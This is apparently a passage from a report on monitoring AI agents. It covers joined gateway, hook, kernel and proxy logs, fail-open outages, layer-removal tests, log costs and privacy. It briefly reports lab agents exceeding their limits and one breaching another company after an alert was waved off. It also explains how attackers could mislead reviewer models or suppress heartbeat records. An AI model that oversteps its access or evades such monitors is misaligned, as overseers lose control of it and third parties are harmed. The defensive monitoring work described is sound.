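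A model that reviews the joined record may be reading text written by an attacker. Yang warns that an attacker who controls the text of an action can use it to target the judges. If the same passage appears in both the gateway log and the joined record, it could mislead the reviewers of both.

Anthropic had a similar concern after its phishing exercise. Staff had shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

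An operator can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer no tools and sending it only fields such as the program, file, host and result. But the reviewer then lacks the user's request, which it needs to judge an action's purpose. Persuasive text can't change the result of a fixed rule such as R3, which checks for a secret file read followed by a connection to an unapproved host.

The gateway and the hook may both send calls to the same classification service and fail open, meaning they allow the calls if the service doesn't answer. One outage then disables both checks, and an attacker might be able to cause it by flooding the service. If both checks fail closed, blocking calls instead, the same outage stops every agent in the company. A compromise is to let routine commands continue inside the sandbox but block connections to new hosts until the service recovers.

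An alert also has no effect if nobody stops the agent. Several laboratories reported in summer 2026 that their agents had gone beyond their intended limits. In one case, according to OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led staff to investigate, but they advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents breached another company.

### Testing by removing a layer

An operator can test the layers with an action that behaves like an attack but puts nothing valuable at risk. For `make test`, the operator can create a repository whose build script reads a fake credentials file and tries to send it to a host the company owns. The fake file has to be on the list of secrets, and the host must not be on the approved list.

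The operator then repeats the test, switching off one layer each time. The table gives the results expected from the design of the example system used for the joined record, but nobody has run this test.

| Switched off | Does the upload fail? | Does R3 raise an alert? | Other expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | the alert leads back to the developer's request |
| Model gateway | yes | yes | the request is missing, and R1 can't check the command |
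| Hook | yes | yes | R2 can't compare the two copies of the command |
| Kernel monitor | yes | no, because the read is missing | nothing connects the proxy's record to a process |
| Egress proxy | yes, because the sandbox has no other way out | no, because the host is missing | the monitor still records the read |

If the upload succeeds with the proxy switched off, traffic can bypass the proxy. The table also shows a weakness of joined rules. When any layer can block an action, all of them have to fail before it gets through, but R3 needs evidence from both the monitor and the proxy, so it stops working when either is unavailable. If each were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other, R3 would be unavailable about 2% of the time.

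Removing one layer at a time can make a useful layer look unnecessary. If two layers catch the same attack, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the attack through. The operator therefore also has to test combinations, and three layers can be on or off in eight combinations. One shortcut is to let every layer record its verdict without blocking, then calculate what each combination would have caught. This misses dependencies between layers, such as a hook that stops working when the gateway's log is unavailable, so some tests should still switch layers off.

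Toyoda and colleagues warn that verifying that a control blocked one action doesn't establish how well it enforces its policy. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf of the monitoring company Coralogix describes tests that try to reach the same forbidden outcome in several ways, including disguised commands and attempts spread over several steps, but he gives no success rates. A test passes only if the action has no outside effect and the block leaves a complete record.

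The records need separate tests. Zhao proposes, but hasn't run, a test that starts with known violations and complete records, then deletes fields or whole entries and signs the shortened log again. The score would count correct "undecidable" answers as well as correct verdicts.

Between full tests, an operator can check that logging still works by scheduling a harmless command. Every hour, an agent could read a test file and contact a test host. If the gateway, hook or sandbox record doesn't arrive, or the three records can't be matched, the operator has a fault to investigate. The command should vary, because an attacker who recognised it could let its records through and suppress others.

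### The cost of keeping three records

Most of the storage goes to repeated messages. At about four bytes per token, the earlier session of 100 rounds takes up 40 megabytes if the gateway stores every request in full, but less than one megabyte if it stores only new messages. For 1,000 such sessions a day, the daily totals are 40 gigabytes and less than one gigabyte.

Dai and colleagues estimate that their outside log needs to be only 1.08 times the size of the harness records it checks. In practice it was 2.78 times as large, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Kernel logs can also grow quickly, and even the mostly short sessions that King and colleagues recorded produced thousands of events on average. Collecting the records also slows the agent, by a few per cent in most published tests.

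How long to keep event records depends on their use. An operator can use the past week's raw kernel events to explain yesterday's theft, but may need older ones to find out who planted a job that runs once a month. The operator could delete routine events after a few weeks and keep process starts, refusals and reads of secret files for longer.

The law may also require some logging. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this applies from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

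Detailed logs are worth stealing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details from access tokens. If a failing test prints a database password, the password can reach the hook's log and then the gateway's. If the test also sends the password to a web service, a proxy that decrypts traffic may store a third copy. Joining the logs puts all the copies in one place.

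The paper suggests encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by purpose and managing how long records are kept. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway stores a hash of each attachment, a fingerprint that lets it check whether two files match without storing their contents. An ordinary hash protects a short password poorly, because an attacker can hash likely guesses until one matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

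Tamper-evident storage also makes personal data harder to delete, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. The operator can encrypt each person's data with a separate key before adding it to the log, then destroy that key when the data has to be deleted. The chain remains intact, but nobody can read that person's entries, including an investigator who later needs them.
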